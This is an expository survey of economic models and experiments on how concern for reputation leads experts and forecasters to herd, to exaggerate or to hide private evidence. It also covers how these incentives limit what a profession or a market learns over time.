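Ottaviani and Sørensen identify two special cases in which an expert who cares about her reputation reports a continuous signal truthfully. In one, there is no prior information, so every value of the state is equally likely beforehand. The economist shaded her forecast because the shared expectation of 2% pulled her estimate away from her evidence. Without a shared expectation, her best guess is what her evidence shows, and she does best to report it. This case is rare, since people who consult experts usually have some idea of what to expect.

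In the other case, signals are either perfect or worthless, and the expert can't tell which kind she has. For example, a diver hired to give the exact position of a wreck has either found it or been misled by her instruments. The position she recorded may be exactly right, and any other point she could name is almost certainly wrong. If the wreck turns up exactly where she said, her employer will conclude that she found it, so she reports the position she recorded even if everyone expected the wreck to be elsewhere.

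An expert can also be honest about evidence that doesn't reflect her ability. For example, an analyst can, without risking her reputation, report a figure that any analyst would have read correctly. Wanting to look accurate becomes a problem when the quality of the evidence depends on who gathered it, and people usually hire experts for that kind of evidence.

In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who has to choose between an expert, who knows the state (a number between −1 and 1), and a quack, who knows nothing. Each speaker knows which they are and wants only to be chosen. The judge has an estimate of the state that is accurate to within a known margin. If only one speaker's claim falls within that margin, she chooses that speaker. If both do, each is equally likely to be the expert, and she can choose either.

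If the judge tossed a coin in such cases, the quack would make moderate claims, because these are the most likely to fall within her margin. Ottaviani and Sørensen found the same pull towards the prior. The judge can remove it by favouring the more extreme of two plausible claims just enough to cancel the advantage of moderation. The quack then has no reason to prefer one claim to another, and the expert does best by telling the truth. With a margin of 0.5, the judge picks the expert 79% of the time, and no other procedure would do better.

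In the earlier model, Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert cares about the evaluator's belief itself, which Bayes' rule determines. Hörner and Onuchic's speakers instead care about which of them a judge chooses, and a judge who is indifferent between them can use her choice to reward boldness. Their main application is to the training of AI chatbots, where people compare answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. The result extends to experts who are imperfectly informed, but it requires a judge who knows that one of the two speakers is better informed and who favours extreme claims by the right amount. The same game also has an equilibrium in which both speakers talk nonsense and the judge picks at random. The result is also of little help to the client of a single analyst, who has nobody to compare her with.

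### An experiment with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the two-signal model on 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball had a coloured core, representing the state, inside a coloured shell, representing the signal. In one urn, every shell matched its core. In the other, the shell's colour revealed nothing about the core. A computer picked an urn at random and drew a ball from it, so the shell matched the core 75% of the time. This setup corresponds to an expected ability of 0.5 and an honesty band from 25% to 75%.

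Half of the participants were reporters and half were evaluators. Reporters chose a plan before seeing the ball. They had to report blue if the shell was blue, but could report either colour if it was orange. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay was proportional to this estimate, up to one euro, and the evaluator was paid for accuracy. They played 64 rounds with changing partners. In half of the rounds 60% of the cores were blue, which is inside the band, and in the other half 80% were blue, which is outside it.

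With 60% blue cores, a reporter who has an orange shell should think there is a two-thirds chance that the core is orange. If the evaluator trusts her, her expected estimate is 44% if she is honest and 22% if she lies. With 80% blue cores, the core is more likely to be blue even after an orange shell, and her expected estimate is 29% if she is honest and 38% if she lies, so misreporting is the only equilibrium. At 60%, honesty and misreporting are both equilibria, because honesty is the better choice only if evaluators think that reporters are honest more than about 57% of the time.

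Once participants had some experience, reporters chose the honest plan 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The difference was statistically significant and in the predicted direction. Still, honesty was less common at 60% than the most favourable equilibrium allows, and more common at 80% than theory predicts. The averages also hide large differences between reporters. About 41% mostly misreported under both priors, and 30% were mostly honest under both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% were mostly honest at 60% and mostly dishonest at 80%, as the theory predicts if reporters and evaluators settle on honesty whenever it is stable.

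The evaluators ranked the four possible results sensibly, but they misjudged the reports that could be lies. The table compares their average estimates with those implied by Bayes' rule, given how often reporters actually told the truth.

| Report and result | 60% blue cores: average estimate | 60% blue cores: Bayes' rule | 80% blue cores: average estimate | 80% blue cores: Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
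| Blue, correct | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Blue, wrong | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |
| Orange, correct | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| Orange, wrong | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |

When 80% of the cores are blue, a mistaken blue report should count less against the reporter, because the reporter is more likely to have seen an orange shell and hidden it, and that shell may well have been right. The evaluators instead punished the mistake more severely. Meloso and colleagues found that the evaluators' behaviour fits a rule of thumb that treats correct reports as honest and incorrect ones as lies. Most of the error came from people who could otherwise update their beliefs well.

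The evaluators' harshness somewhat discouraged lying. At a prior of 80%, given how reporters behaved, evaluators who followed Bayes' rule would have given misreporting an advantage of about 22 percentage points over honesty, while the actual evaluators gave it about 10. At a prior of 60%, honesty had an advantage of only 2.4 points, which may explain why reporters did not learn to prefer it. At 80%, where the incentive to misreport was clearer, honest plans became less common with experience.

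In further sessions, the experimenters replaced the evaluators with computers. One program applied Bayes' rule and treated every report as honest. With this program, the share of honest plans rose to about 66% when 60% of the cores were blue, but stayed at about a third when 80% were. Another program started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, and reporters treated it as they had treated people. Trust therefore made reporters more honest on the uncertain question, as the theory predicts, although a third of plans remained dishonest even when honesty would have earned twice as much.

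The experiment supports the honesty band better than Roider and Voskort's results supported copying, perhaps because reporters here had nothing at stake except the evaluator's opinion. It is weaker evidence of how much lying reputation causes, because reporters in every session earned more when evaluators thought better of them, and some of the misreporting at 60% may have been confusion. It also could not test whether experts hide how strong their evidence is, because a shell could only be blue or orange.

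## When does a career reward dissent instead?

So far, an expert's reputation has depended on her own record, regardless of how many others were also right. Some forecasters are instead rewarded for beating the others. The *Wall Street Journal* surveys economists twice a year, and Ottaviani and Sørensen note that it typically writes about the most accurate forecaster of the previous six months. An economist who comes fifth gets no article, even if her forecast was nearly as good.

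### When only the best forecast counts

Suppose 100 forecasters have to predict either A or B. They all have the same information and think A has a 60% chance and B a 40% chance. Those who are right share a $100 prize. If everyone says A, each gets $1 if A happens and nothing if it doesn't, so each expects 60 cents. A lone dissenter who says B would collect the whole $100 if B happened, so she expects $40, even though she thinks her prediction is probably wrong.

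Others will join her, and each new dissenter lowers the expected payoff from dissenting. The switching stops when 60 forecasters say A and 40 say B. A correct prediction of A then pays $1.67 and a correct prediction of B pays $2.50, so either choice earns $1 on average. Anyone who switched sides after that would make the other side slightly more crowded and expect about 98 cents.

Forty people are now publicly predicting an outcome they consider unlikely, and a client who consults only one of them will be misled. But a client who reads all 100 predictions can infer from the split that A has a 60% chance, which she could not have done if everyone had honestly predicted A. She still cannot tell which forecasters are skilled, because the winners knew no more than the losers.

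Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, built a model of economic forecasters on this idea. People who use forecasts intensively watch each forecaster's performance closely, but occasional users go to whoever did best last time. An employer therefore values both accuracy and the publicity that comes from winning. A forecaster who publishes the number x expects a wage of

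w − s(μ − x)² + bP × f(x)/n(x)

Here w is her base wage, μ is the average of the possible outcomes, f(x) is the probability of x, n(x) is the number of forecasters who publish x, and P is the value of the publicity. The employer decides how much to reward accuracy (s) and publicity (b).

Suppose growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If 100 forecasters are paid only for accuracy, they all publish 2%. If they are paid only for publicity, 25 publish 1%, 50 publish 2% and 25 publish 3%, matching the probabilities. If the publicity is worth $100 and straying one point from 2% costs a forecaster $1 on average, 14 publish 1%, 72 publish 2% and 14 publish 3%. The average forecast is 2% in every case. Laster and colleagues offer this as one reason firms keep producing forecasts that do worse than the published average.

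The model also predicts that forecasters whose employers most want publicity will stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues tested this on 1,197 forecasts of American growth that the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* published between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points. Those at industrial corporations, which use forecasts mainly for internal planning, differed by 0.37 points. This fits the model, but independent forecasters also made the largest errors, so they may have had worse evidence.

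Another possibility is what Laster and colleagues call the "Rolodex hypothesis", after the desktop card index. Journalists who want a range of views call a well-known optimist and a well-known pessimist, whether or not either has been right. If this hypothesis is correct, a forecaster who departs from the consensus should do so in the same direction every year. In the contest model, a forecaster has to win occasionally to benefit, and she has no reason to stay on the same side of the consensus.

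### Exaggerating private evidence

Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed a contest between forecasters who, unlike those in that model, have private signals. Suppose an economist shares the general expectation of 2% growth but has private evidence that points to 4%, so her honest forecast is 3%. She competes with a very large number of rivals, and those who hit the exact figure share the prize. Her expected prize is therefore the chance that her forecast is right, divided by the number of rivals who would also be right.

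Suppose her rivals' evidence is as good as hers and they all publish honest forecasts, which are mostly close to 2%. If she publishes 3.25% instead of 3%, her chance of hitting the exact figure falls by 6%, but the number of rivals sharing the prize with her if she wins falls by 25%. This is because figures just above her best guess are almost as likely as the guess itself, while the number of rivals forecasting a given figure drops quickly as it gets further from 2%.

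She would in fact do best to publish 4%, as though the general expectation did not exist. Her rivals can reason in the same way, though, and once they exaggerate too, they are more spread out and she gains less by moving. In equilibrium, each forecaster gives her own evidence the weight

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ is the precision of her evidence and ν that of the shared expectation (precision is one divided by the variance). If the two are equally precise, the weight is 0.62, compared with 0.5 in an honest forecast. The economist publishes 3.24%. In the reputational model, with clients who believed that she was honest, she published 2.5%.

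A reader who understands the contest can undo this exaggeration. The forecast is 1.24 points above the shared expectation, and dividing that gap by 0.62 gives 2 points, so the economist's evidence pointed to 4%. The published forecast is less accurate than an honest one, but it still contains the economist's information. When experts protect their reputations by giving vague answers, readers cannot recover what they knew.

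Most forecasters probably care about both their reputations and winning. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013) combines the two motives in one model. If growth has a standard deviation of one point, the economist is honest when reputation has a weight of 20% and the contest 80%. She exaggerates if reputation has less weight than that, and shades her forecast towards 2% if it has more. At a weight of one-third, for example, she publishes 2.7%. Once reputation has half the weight, clients can no longer recover exactly what she knows.

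The 20% depends on how the model measures the two rewards, so it is a poor guide to real forecasters. But the model shows that a forecaster may keep shading her forecasts even when clients allow for it. With reputation alone, no fixed amount of shading was stable. Here the chance of winning the contest gives her a reason to limit how far she shades.

### Jobs that work like contests

A career can reward risk in much the same way without a formal prize. Davies (2022), in *Why do experts give simple advice?*, describes an expert who can either recommend an action outright or name a condition under which to take it. The condition is informative only if she is competent, and nobody knows whether she is. In one of Davies's examples, she has a 25% chance of being competent, outright advice is right half the time, and conditional advice is right 60% of the time. Conditional advice also tests her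 competence, so her reputation rises to 37.5% if the advice is right and falls to 6% if it is wrong. Outright advice leaves her reputation at 25%.

If she keeps her job as long as her reputation is at least 25%, she is safe giving outright advice, but she will lose it 40% of the time if she gives conditional advice. If she wants a promotion that requires a reputation of 30%, outright advice will never get it for her, while conditional advice will 60% of the time. An expert whose reputation is already good enough therefore has a reason to avoid being tested, while one who needs a better reputation has a reason to seek a test, for example by contradicting the consensus.

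### Experts who know how good they are

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters shade their predictions towards the prior because they do not know their own ability. If experts know how good their evidence is, an extreme forecast can instead signal ability.

Suppose that, in an honest forecast, an able economist gives her own evidence a weight of 80% and a weak one gives hers 20%. If growth averages 2% with a standard deviation of one point, the able economist's forecasts are typically 0.9 points from 2% and the weak one's 0.45. The weak economist stays closer to the average because she knows her evidence is more erratic and discounts it. Clients can therefore treat a forecast far from 2% as a sign of ability even before the growth figure comes out, which tempts the weak economist to exaggerate. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Brett Trueman with the first analysis of this problem, in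 1994.

In *Herding over the career*, Avery and Chevalier (1999) found that managers herd if they have no private knowledge of their ability and anti-herd if they have enough. In the opening example, half the stock analysts had signals that were right 90% of the time and half had worthless ones. Suppose each analyst now knows which kind she is and has to predict whether the company, which has an 80% chance of meeting its target, will meet it or miss it.

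An able analyst with bad news thinks the company has a 31% chance of meeting the target, so she predicts a miss. A weak analyst learns nothing from her signal and always thinks the chance is 80%. If everyone were honest, only able analysts would predict a miss. Clients would then be certain that anyone who predicted a miss was able, even if the company met its target. So every weak analyst would want to predict a miss too.

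In equilibrium, weak analysts predict a miss 19% of the time. This table shows the reputations that result.

| Prediction | Reputation if right | Reputation if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company will meet its target | 53% | 11% |
| The company will miss its target | 83% | 35% |

A weak analyst expects a reputation of 44% whichever prediction she makes. When analysts did not know their ability, the consensus was strong enough that those with bad news did not report it. When they do know it, able analysts report their bad news, but some weak analysts also contradict the consensus without evidence. As a result, the chance of a miss when an analyst predicts one is 49%, compared with 69% if weak analysts were honest.

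Marinovic and colleagues add that the temptation to exaggerate depends on how firm the shared expectation is. Suppose the economists are forecasting something much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of ten points instead of one. Both kinds of economist then rely almost entirely on their own evidence. The able one's forecasts are typically 10 points from the shared expectation and the weak one's 9.8, so observers can learn almost nothing about ability from boldness. Experts who know their own ability therefore have most to gain from dissent on questions where others are fairly sure of the answer.

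*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) studies decision makers who can ask for advice. Those who care about their reputations contradict both the prior and their advisers' recommendations more than they should. Some choose not to consult anyone, even though advice is free. The advice also gets worse, because advisers who care only about the outcome anticipate this behaviour and distort their recommendations.

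### Being the only able one

An expert may also be worth more when few others are competent. A client who already has one reliable adviser gains less from a second who knows the same things. Effinger and Polborn (2001), in *Herding and anti-herding*, assume that an expert is most valuable when she is the only able one. If this advantage is large enough, the second expert to speak always opposes the first, but otherwise she may copy the first.

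Scharfstein and Stein's worked example of two managers, in which the first has invested and the second has a bad signal, can show how large the advantage has to be. Suppose the market expects the second manager to follow her signal. If she invests, the market will on average put the chance that both managers are able at 37% and the chance that only she is at 19%. If she stays out, they can't both be able, because two able managers never disagree, but the chance that only she is able rises to 33%.

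Suppose an able manager is worth 1 if her colleague is also able. If being the only able manager is worth less than 2.5, the second manager prefers to copy the first despite her own bad signal. Above 2.5, she prefers to act on that signal. Above about 11, she would oppose her colleague even if her signal were good and so agreed with his. The market would then learn nothing from her dissent, just as it learned nothing when she always copied. In this example, rivalry produces honest behaviour only when being the only able manager is worth between 2.5 and about 11.

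Whether competition encourages dissent can depend on the experts' initial reputations. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, found that two competing experts with the same initial reputation can both report everything they know. But an expert who starts ahead may prefer to give the same answer as her rival, because the outcome will then do little to show which of them is better, and she keeps her lead. The rival has the opposite interest, since to catch up she needs to be right about something the leader got wrong.

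### Do experts grow bolder or more cautious?

These theories disagree about how people change over a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, predict that managers start out bold and become too cautious. In their model, managers know how good their information is and make a series of decisions about the same project. The market sees each decision but never learns which one was right, so it must judge ability from the decisions alone.

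The two economists who know their ability can illustrate the logic. Suppose each forecasts the same year's growth three times, with new evidence of the same quality each time. If they are honest, their forecasts typically move by these amounts:

| Economist | First forecast, distance from 2% | First revision | Second revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.89 points | 0.30 points | 0.18 points |
| Weak | 0.45 points | 0.37 points | 0.31 points |

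The able economist moves her forecast further at first because she trusts her evidence, and less afterwards because her first forecast was already good. Someone who wants to look able will therefore exaggerate her first forecast and then stick to it when new evidence contradicts it. In this theory, the caution that comes with age is a reluctance to contradict oneself, which need not mean agreeing with others. This caution also depends on staying with one question. A manager who moved to a new project every year would always be making a first decision and would have no reason to become cautious.

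Avery and Chevalier suggest that young managers herd because they know little about their own ability, while older ones have learned how good they are and exaggerate their differences from the consensus. This requires experts to learn about their own ability faster than the market does. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that forecasters who misreport their evidence would learn faster, because they know what it showed. If employers could see all of a forecaster's evidence, they would learn about her ability as quickly as she did, and she would not grow bolder with age for this reason. The prediction fits data in which older forecasters stray further from the consensus, though the data have other possible explanations.

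Lukyanov and Vlasova also predict that advisers with strong reputations will be cautious, but for a different reason. In their model, an adviser puts her reputation to the test only when she recommends something risky. Suppose risky recommendations succeed 90% of the time when they come from able advisers and 50% of the time when they come from weak ones. If clients think there is a 20% chance that an adviser is able, she protects her reputation by recommending a risk only if she thinks it has at least a 58% chance of success. That threshold rises to 70% if clients think there is a 50% chance that she is able, and to 82% if they think there is an 80% chance. Clients expect more successes from an adviser with a better reputation, so she has to be surer of success to protect it. If clients notice that she recommends only the safest risks, they will expect even more of her.

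Lukyanov and Vlasova's further reason is that clients follow admired advisers more often and so see more of their failures. But in their equations, this doesn't affect when an adviser recommends a risk, because clients also see more of her successes. The prediction instead depends on assuming that, as reputation rises, the damage from a failure grows enough relative to the benefit from a success. If the benefit grows faster, the most admired advisers take the most risks, as one of the paper's examples shows. Lukyanov and Vlasova also simulate an adviser with two decisions to make. She takes more risks at the start if she has a poor reputation to improve, and fewer if she already has a good one.

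Other models predict that a good reputation makes people less likely to herd. In *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a high reputation gives decision makers confidence in their private signals and protects them if their decisions turn out badly. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions under which fund managers with good reputations pay to gather their own information while those with poor reputations copy others.

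Both predictions can follow from the same numbers. The stock analyst who does not know her ability hides her bad news when her reputation is 50%. A reputation above 75% gives her reason to expect her signals to be right more than 80% of the time, so the bad news outweighs the 80% consensus and she can report it. She also cannot avoid a test by agreeing with everyone else, because the client will check whether the company met its target. Lukyanov and Vlasova's adviser can avoid a test by recommending the safe option, and her reputation does not make her evidence more convincing to her. Senior people should therefore be bolder where clients check every answer, and more cautious where only unconventional advice is tested.

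### Conditions for copying and dissent

Each row of this table changes one condition and holds the others fixed. Real careers combine several of these changes, and the models give no general rule for which will have the most influence.

| What differs | Favours copying or caution | Favours dissent or boldness |
|---|---|---|
| How the reward is shared | Each expert gains from being right, however many others are right | Only the best forecast wins, or those who are right share a prize |
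| The reputation a job requires | The expert's present reputation is enough | The expert needs a better reputation than she has |
| Knowledge of one's own ability | The expert knows no more than the evaluator | The expert knows much more than the evaluator |
| The shared expectation, if experts know their ability | Weak, so bold forecasts say little about ability | Firm, so bold forecasts suggest good evidence |
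| The value of other able experts | An able expert is worth as much when others are able | An able expert is worth much more when she is the only one |
| Position among rivals | Ahead | Behind |
| Decisions on one question whose answer never comes out | Later decisions, where a large revision looks like an admission of error | The first decision, where a large move looks like confidence |
| A high reputation | Conventional advice is never tested, and failures cost admired experts more | All advice is tested, and a good reputation is a reason to trust one's own evidence |

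## What happens to a profession's learning when its members guard their reputations?

A client who reads only one analyst cares whether that analyst is honest, but the public relies on the whole profession and needs many analysts, each with a little evidence, to eventually lead it to the right answer. Economists have worked out when people who choose one after another, with no reputation to protect, eventually get the answer right. Their result provides a baseline for judging how much of a profession's failure to learn is due to career concerns.

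### When a line of observers reaches the truth

In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) studied lines like Ann's, in which people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. They showed that when a question has two possible answers, the line settles on the right one if signals are unbounded and each person acts on her own best estimate. In a draft with the same title, Smith and Sørensen (1996) state that a line can settle on the wrong answer only if signals are bounded.

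Suppose the company in the opening example is going to miss its target. Each analyst's signal comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −0.5 if the company will miss and on +0.5 if it will meet the target. These signals point the right way 69% of the time, but a few are far stronger than the rest. If everyone wrongly believes there is a 90% chance that the company will meet its target, about one analyst in 22 receives bad news strong enough to change her mind. When she says she has changed her mind, everyone who hears her knows that her evidence outweighed the shared belief, so their estimate of the chance immediately falls below 50%.

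As long as somebody might still change her mind, choices carry information and the shared belief keeps moving. The belief can therefore settle only at certainty, and that certainty must be in the right answer, because people who use Bayes' rule are wrong 1% of the time when they are 99% sure and never wrong when they are completely sure.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. If everyone wrongly believes 99% instead of 90%, only about one analyst in 47,000 receives strong enough bad news. The theorem also assumes that people want the same thing. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, the shared belief can settle at a point where no one can draw a decisive lesson from past choices, and each group keeps splitting between two actions forever.

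Unbounded signals guarantee only that somebody will eventually hold strong evidence. The public learns of that evidence when its holder acts on it, and career concerns can keep her from acting without making the evidence any weaker. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's example, a manager has proof that a project will fail but invests anyway to avoid contradicting a colleague, so anyone watching her learns nothing about the proof.

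### A profession no wiser than its first member

Ottaviani and Sørensen extended their model of a single adviser to a series of experts who answer the same question in turn. Each expert hears the earlier reports, and the evaluator judges all the experts once the truth is known. In one example from the multiplicative linear model, the question is yes-or-no and both answers start out equally likely. Signals range from −1 to 1, half of the experts are able, and expected ability is 0.5.

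The first expert says "yes" if her signal is positive, which raises the shared belief in "yes" from 50% to 62.5%. The second expert can say something informative only if the shared belief is between 49.3% and 50.7%. She therefore says "yes" whatever her signal is, the belief stays at 62.5%, and every later expert is in the same position. The profession is right 62.5% of the time, however many members it has.

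The later experts do have useful evidence. In about 23% of cases, the second expert's signal leads her to think the first expert was probably wrong. She would still say "yes" even after the strongest possible contrary signal, which would lower her belief in "yes" to 36%.

Now suppose that people with the same signals are investing their own money, and that a success earns as much as a failure loses. The first investor's choice also moves the shared belief to 62.5%. But the second investor stays out if her signal is below −0.5, because she thinks failure is more likely than success. If she stays out, the belief falls to 43%, and if she invests, it rises to 68%. If the next two people also invest, it rises to 71% and then 73%. If the fifth then stays out, it drops to 49%.

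A strong contrary signal can change an investor's mind until the shared belief reaches 75%. The strongest such signal is three times as likely if the answer is "no", which is just enough to lower a 75% belief to even odds. The belief gets ever closer to 75% (or to 25%, if the line turns against the investment) without reaching it. Ottaviani and Sørensen noted in a 2002 version of their paper that learning can still slow to a stop in this case. The investors are eventually right 75% of the time.

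To see why the experts stop sooner, suppose clients expected the second expert to behave like the second investor and say "no" only if her signal was below −0.5. They would take "no" as a sign of strong evidence and "yes" as a sign of weak evidence. A mistaken "no" would then cut her reputation from 50% to 20%, while a mistaken "yes" would cut it only to 43%. An expert with a signal of −0.5, who thinks the two answers equally likely to be right, would expect a reputation of 42% from "no" and 49% from "yes". Only experts with almost the strongest possible contrary evidence would still say "no", and experts would then stop using the word, just as they stopped using "definitely yes".

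The gap between experts and investors widens as the profession gets better:

| Share of people who are able | Investors are eventually right | Experts guarding their reputations are eventually right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 95% | 72.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 74.8% |

In the last row, signals are nearly unbounded, and the investors come close to the truth, as Smith and Sørensen's theorem suggests. The experts have the same evidence, but they still stop learning after one report, because that report moves the shared belief above two-thirds, where no expert in this model is credible.

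If experts honestly published their exact probabilities, readers could work out every signal, and the latest report would contain everything the profession knew. If half of the experts were able, readers of a hundred such reports would be right more than 99% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit this point to Ivo Welch, who studied stock analysts' recommendations. To get herding, he had to assume that analysts could say only things like "buy", "hold" or "sell". In the reputational model, experts end up with a vocabulary this small even though they can publish any number.

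The public also does not learn which experts are able. The first expert's reputation rises to 60% if she is right and falls to 33% if she is wrong. Every later expert's reputation stays at 50%, because they would have made the same reports whatever they knew.

It is also hard to get members of such a profession to use their own signals again. If new public evidence lowered the shared belief from 62.5% to 55%, the next expert would still ignore her own signal, while investors close to their limit of 75% would respond to any contrary news. The experts' narrow limits occur only in the yes-or-no version of the model, but learning also fails when the state can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, in this case, only a finite number of experts ever say anything informative, unless the state is exactly zero. The proof assumes that every informative report carries some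 minimum amount of information. Without this assumption, experts might speak informatively for ever, but their reports would add less and less.

### When the two kinds of herding stop together

With only two possible signals, concern for reputation need not make learning worse. Suppose signals are right 70% of the time and the shared belief starts at 55%. In a line of experts, each reports honestly as long as that belief is between 30% and 70%. In a line of investors with equal stakes on both sides, each follows her signal over the same range. One good signal raises the belief to 74% and learning stops in both lines, while one bad signal lowers it to 34% and learning continues in both. An observer who saw only the choices could not tell which line was which.

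They match because an expert with only two possible signals names the more likely outcome, and an investor with equal stakes would back the same one.

If success instead earns 2 and failure loses 1, others learn less from the investors than from the experts. When the chance of success starts at 55%, even an investor with a bad signal still puts it at 34%, just above the one-third she needs to break even. Every investor therefore invests, and nobody learns anything from their choices. Experts who care only about their reputations would still report their signals honestly at 55%. Ottaviani and Sørensen observe that hiring people who care about reputation instead of profit may therefore improve the public's information.

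### Why prices can stop short of the truth

In a financial market, the price rises as people buy, which can keep a sequence of traders learning even if their signals are bounded. Suppose an asset will pay either $100 or nothing, and traders share the belief that it has an 80% chance of paying, so it trades at about $80. A trader who gets bad news that is right 70% of the time values the asset at about $63. She still believes it will probably pay, but she sells because it is overpriced, and the price falls.

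Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that price changes prevent herding when traders are uncertain only about how an event has affected the asset's value. Traders may herd if they are also unsure whether an event has occurred. But in every version of Avery and Zemsky's model, the price eventually reaches the asset's true value.

That no longer holds if traders care about their careers. In *Information Aggregation in Financial Markets with Career Concerns* (2004, final version 2008), Dasgupta and Prat added fund managers who care about both profit and reputation. In each period, either a fund manager or someone trading for unrelated reasons buys or sells one unit of an asset. A market maker sets buying and selling prices that allow for what each order reveals. When the asset pays out, clients look at what their manager did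 and revise their opinion of her.

The table illustrates the case of a manager with bad news. Half of managers have signals that are right 90% of the time, and the other half have worthless signals. Half of all trades come from people with no information. Clients expect managers to trade on their signals, and the manager values each percentage point of reputation at 10 cents.

| Price | Extra profit from selling instead of buying | Reputation lost by selling instead of buying | Value of that reputation |
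|---|---|---|---|
| $80.00 | $32.13 | 13 points | $1.25 |
| $95.00 | $11.17 | 37 points | $3.72 |
| $99.00 | $2.44 | 45 points | $4.54 |
| $99.90 | $0.25 | 47 points | $4.74 |

The profit shrinks because, as the price nears $100, bad news changes a manager's estimate of the asset's value less and less. The harm to the manager's reputation from selling doesn't shrink, because a seller will almost certainly turn out to have been wrong. The two are equal at a price of about $98. Slightly above that, managers with bad news sell only some of the time, and by $99 they all buy. The market maker knows that these purchases reveal nothing, so the price stops moving. In about one case in a hundred, the asset is worthless, and the price stays near $99 until this comes out.

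Dasgupta and Prat prove that such a limit exists whenever managers care at all about their reputations, no matter how many trades take place. In the illustration, the loss is small, but it grows with the weight managers put on reputation. If they cared about almost nothing else, they would trade honestly only at prices between $30 and $70, the same range in which experts with two possible signals report honestly. In the worst case, the price could never rise above about $67 or fall below about $33. That would require reputation to matter far more than profit, nearly all managers to have almost worthless signals, and the few able ones to be almost always right.

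Dasgupta and Prat predict that stronger career concerns make markets less informative but also more liquid and less volatile, so they look healthy by some common measures. Because trades reveal less, the market maker can narrow the gap between the buying and selling prices, and the price fluctuates less.

If some traders have no career concerns, the price eventually converges on the truth, because they trade on their signals at any price. Near the limit, however, the price moves only when one of them trades, so convergence can take very long if they are rare. Roider and Voskort tested this theory in an experiment and found little support for it.

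### Questions with many possible answers

Ottaviani and Sørensen's stopping result and Dasgupta and Prat's price limit both assume that no private signal is conclusive. The economist forecasting growth has normally distributed signals, which can be arbitrarily strong. Her question also has many possible answers, which complicates the benchmark.

Suppose growth will be 1%, 2% or 3%. A very high signal can make an economist almost certain that growth will be 3%, and a very low one that it will be 1%. No signal can make her almost certain of 2%, because any signal that counts against 1% counts in favour of 3%. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, show that people who decide one after another can still learn the truth if the signals satisfy "excludability". This means that, for any wrong choice, somebody could receive a signal that convinces her the right choice is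 better, even if she then picks a different wrong one.

They simulate a line of people with normally distributed signals who choose between three actions, each of which is best in one of three states. The true state is the middle one, but people start out giving it only a 10% chance, with 35% on the low state and 55% on the high one. At first, no signal could lead anyone to choose the middle action, so the first person chooses wrongly, as do several after her. But very high signals move people off the low action, and very low signals move them off the high one. This switching gradually convinces observers that the state is the middle one, and the line settles on the middle action.

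The result depends on people's preferences as well as their information. It holds if people's preference between any two actions reverses at most once as the state rises, as it does for someone who wants her forecast to be as close as possible to actual growth. With other preferences and the same signals, a line of people can get stuck on a wrong action because only strong evidence for the middle state would change anyone's mind, and the signals can't provide it.

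Kartik and colleagues also reduce the problem to checking whether the best action is already beyond doubt at every shared belief where people would ignore their own signals. If it is, the people in line learn which action is best. The theorem assumes that a person's payoff depends only on her own action and the state, so it doesn't cover experts who are rewarded with reputation. But the same check shows the problem with the yes-or-no experts, who ignore their signals at almost every belief, including many at which the answer is still very uncertain.

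Economists who only wanted to be accurate would therefore learn the truth about growth. It is unknown whether economists who guard their reputations would learn it too. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that an economist with normally distributed signals can always credibly report "above" or "below" the shared expectation, so their proof that communication must stop does not apply. But they don't prove that a line of such experts would learn the truth, and their argument covers only the first one. It assumes that growth is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below 2%, which is no longer true once the first economist has said "above". Even if every later economist could say something informative, that would not guarantee that they learned the truth. The investors with graded signals kept revealing information forever, but their shared belief never passed 75%.

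### Experts who know their own ability

Experts who know exactly how good they are can also keep communicating. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in the multiplicative linear model such experts can say something informative whatever the prior. A report that only the most able experts would risk making improves an expert's reputation even if it proves wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen don't prove complete learning here either, but it follows from the arithmetic in the opening example.

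When the analysts in that example knew their own ability and the shared belief that the company would meet its target was 80%, the weak ones predicted a miss 19% of the time. If that belief rises to 99%, weak analysts predict a miss about 10% of the time. An able analyst with bad news then thinks the company has a 92% chance of meeting its target, but she still predicts a miss because she expects a reputation of 53% from doing so and 47% from agreeing with the consensus.

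Clients still learn something from her prediction. She is about five times as likely to predict a miss when the company will miss as when it won't, so predicting one lowers the shared belief that it won't miss from 99% to 95%. This ratio stays close to five however firm the shared belief becomes. Reports therefore always carry information, and if analysts keep behaving this way, the belief can settle only on the truth.

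Investors with the same signals and equal stakes would not learn as much. Once their shared belief passed 90%, even an able investor's bad news could not outweigh it, and everyone would invest. In this case career concerns improve what the public learns, but the analysts never come to agree. If the company is going to meet its target, one analyst in ten will still predict a miss when clients are practically certain the company will succeed.

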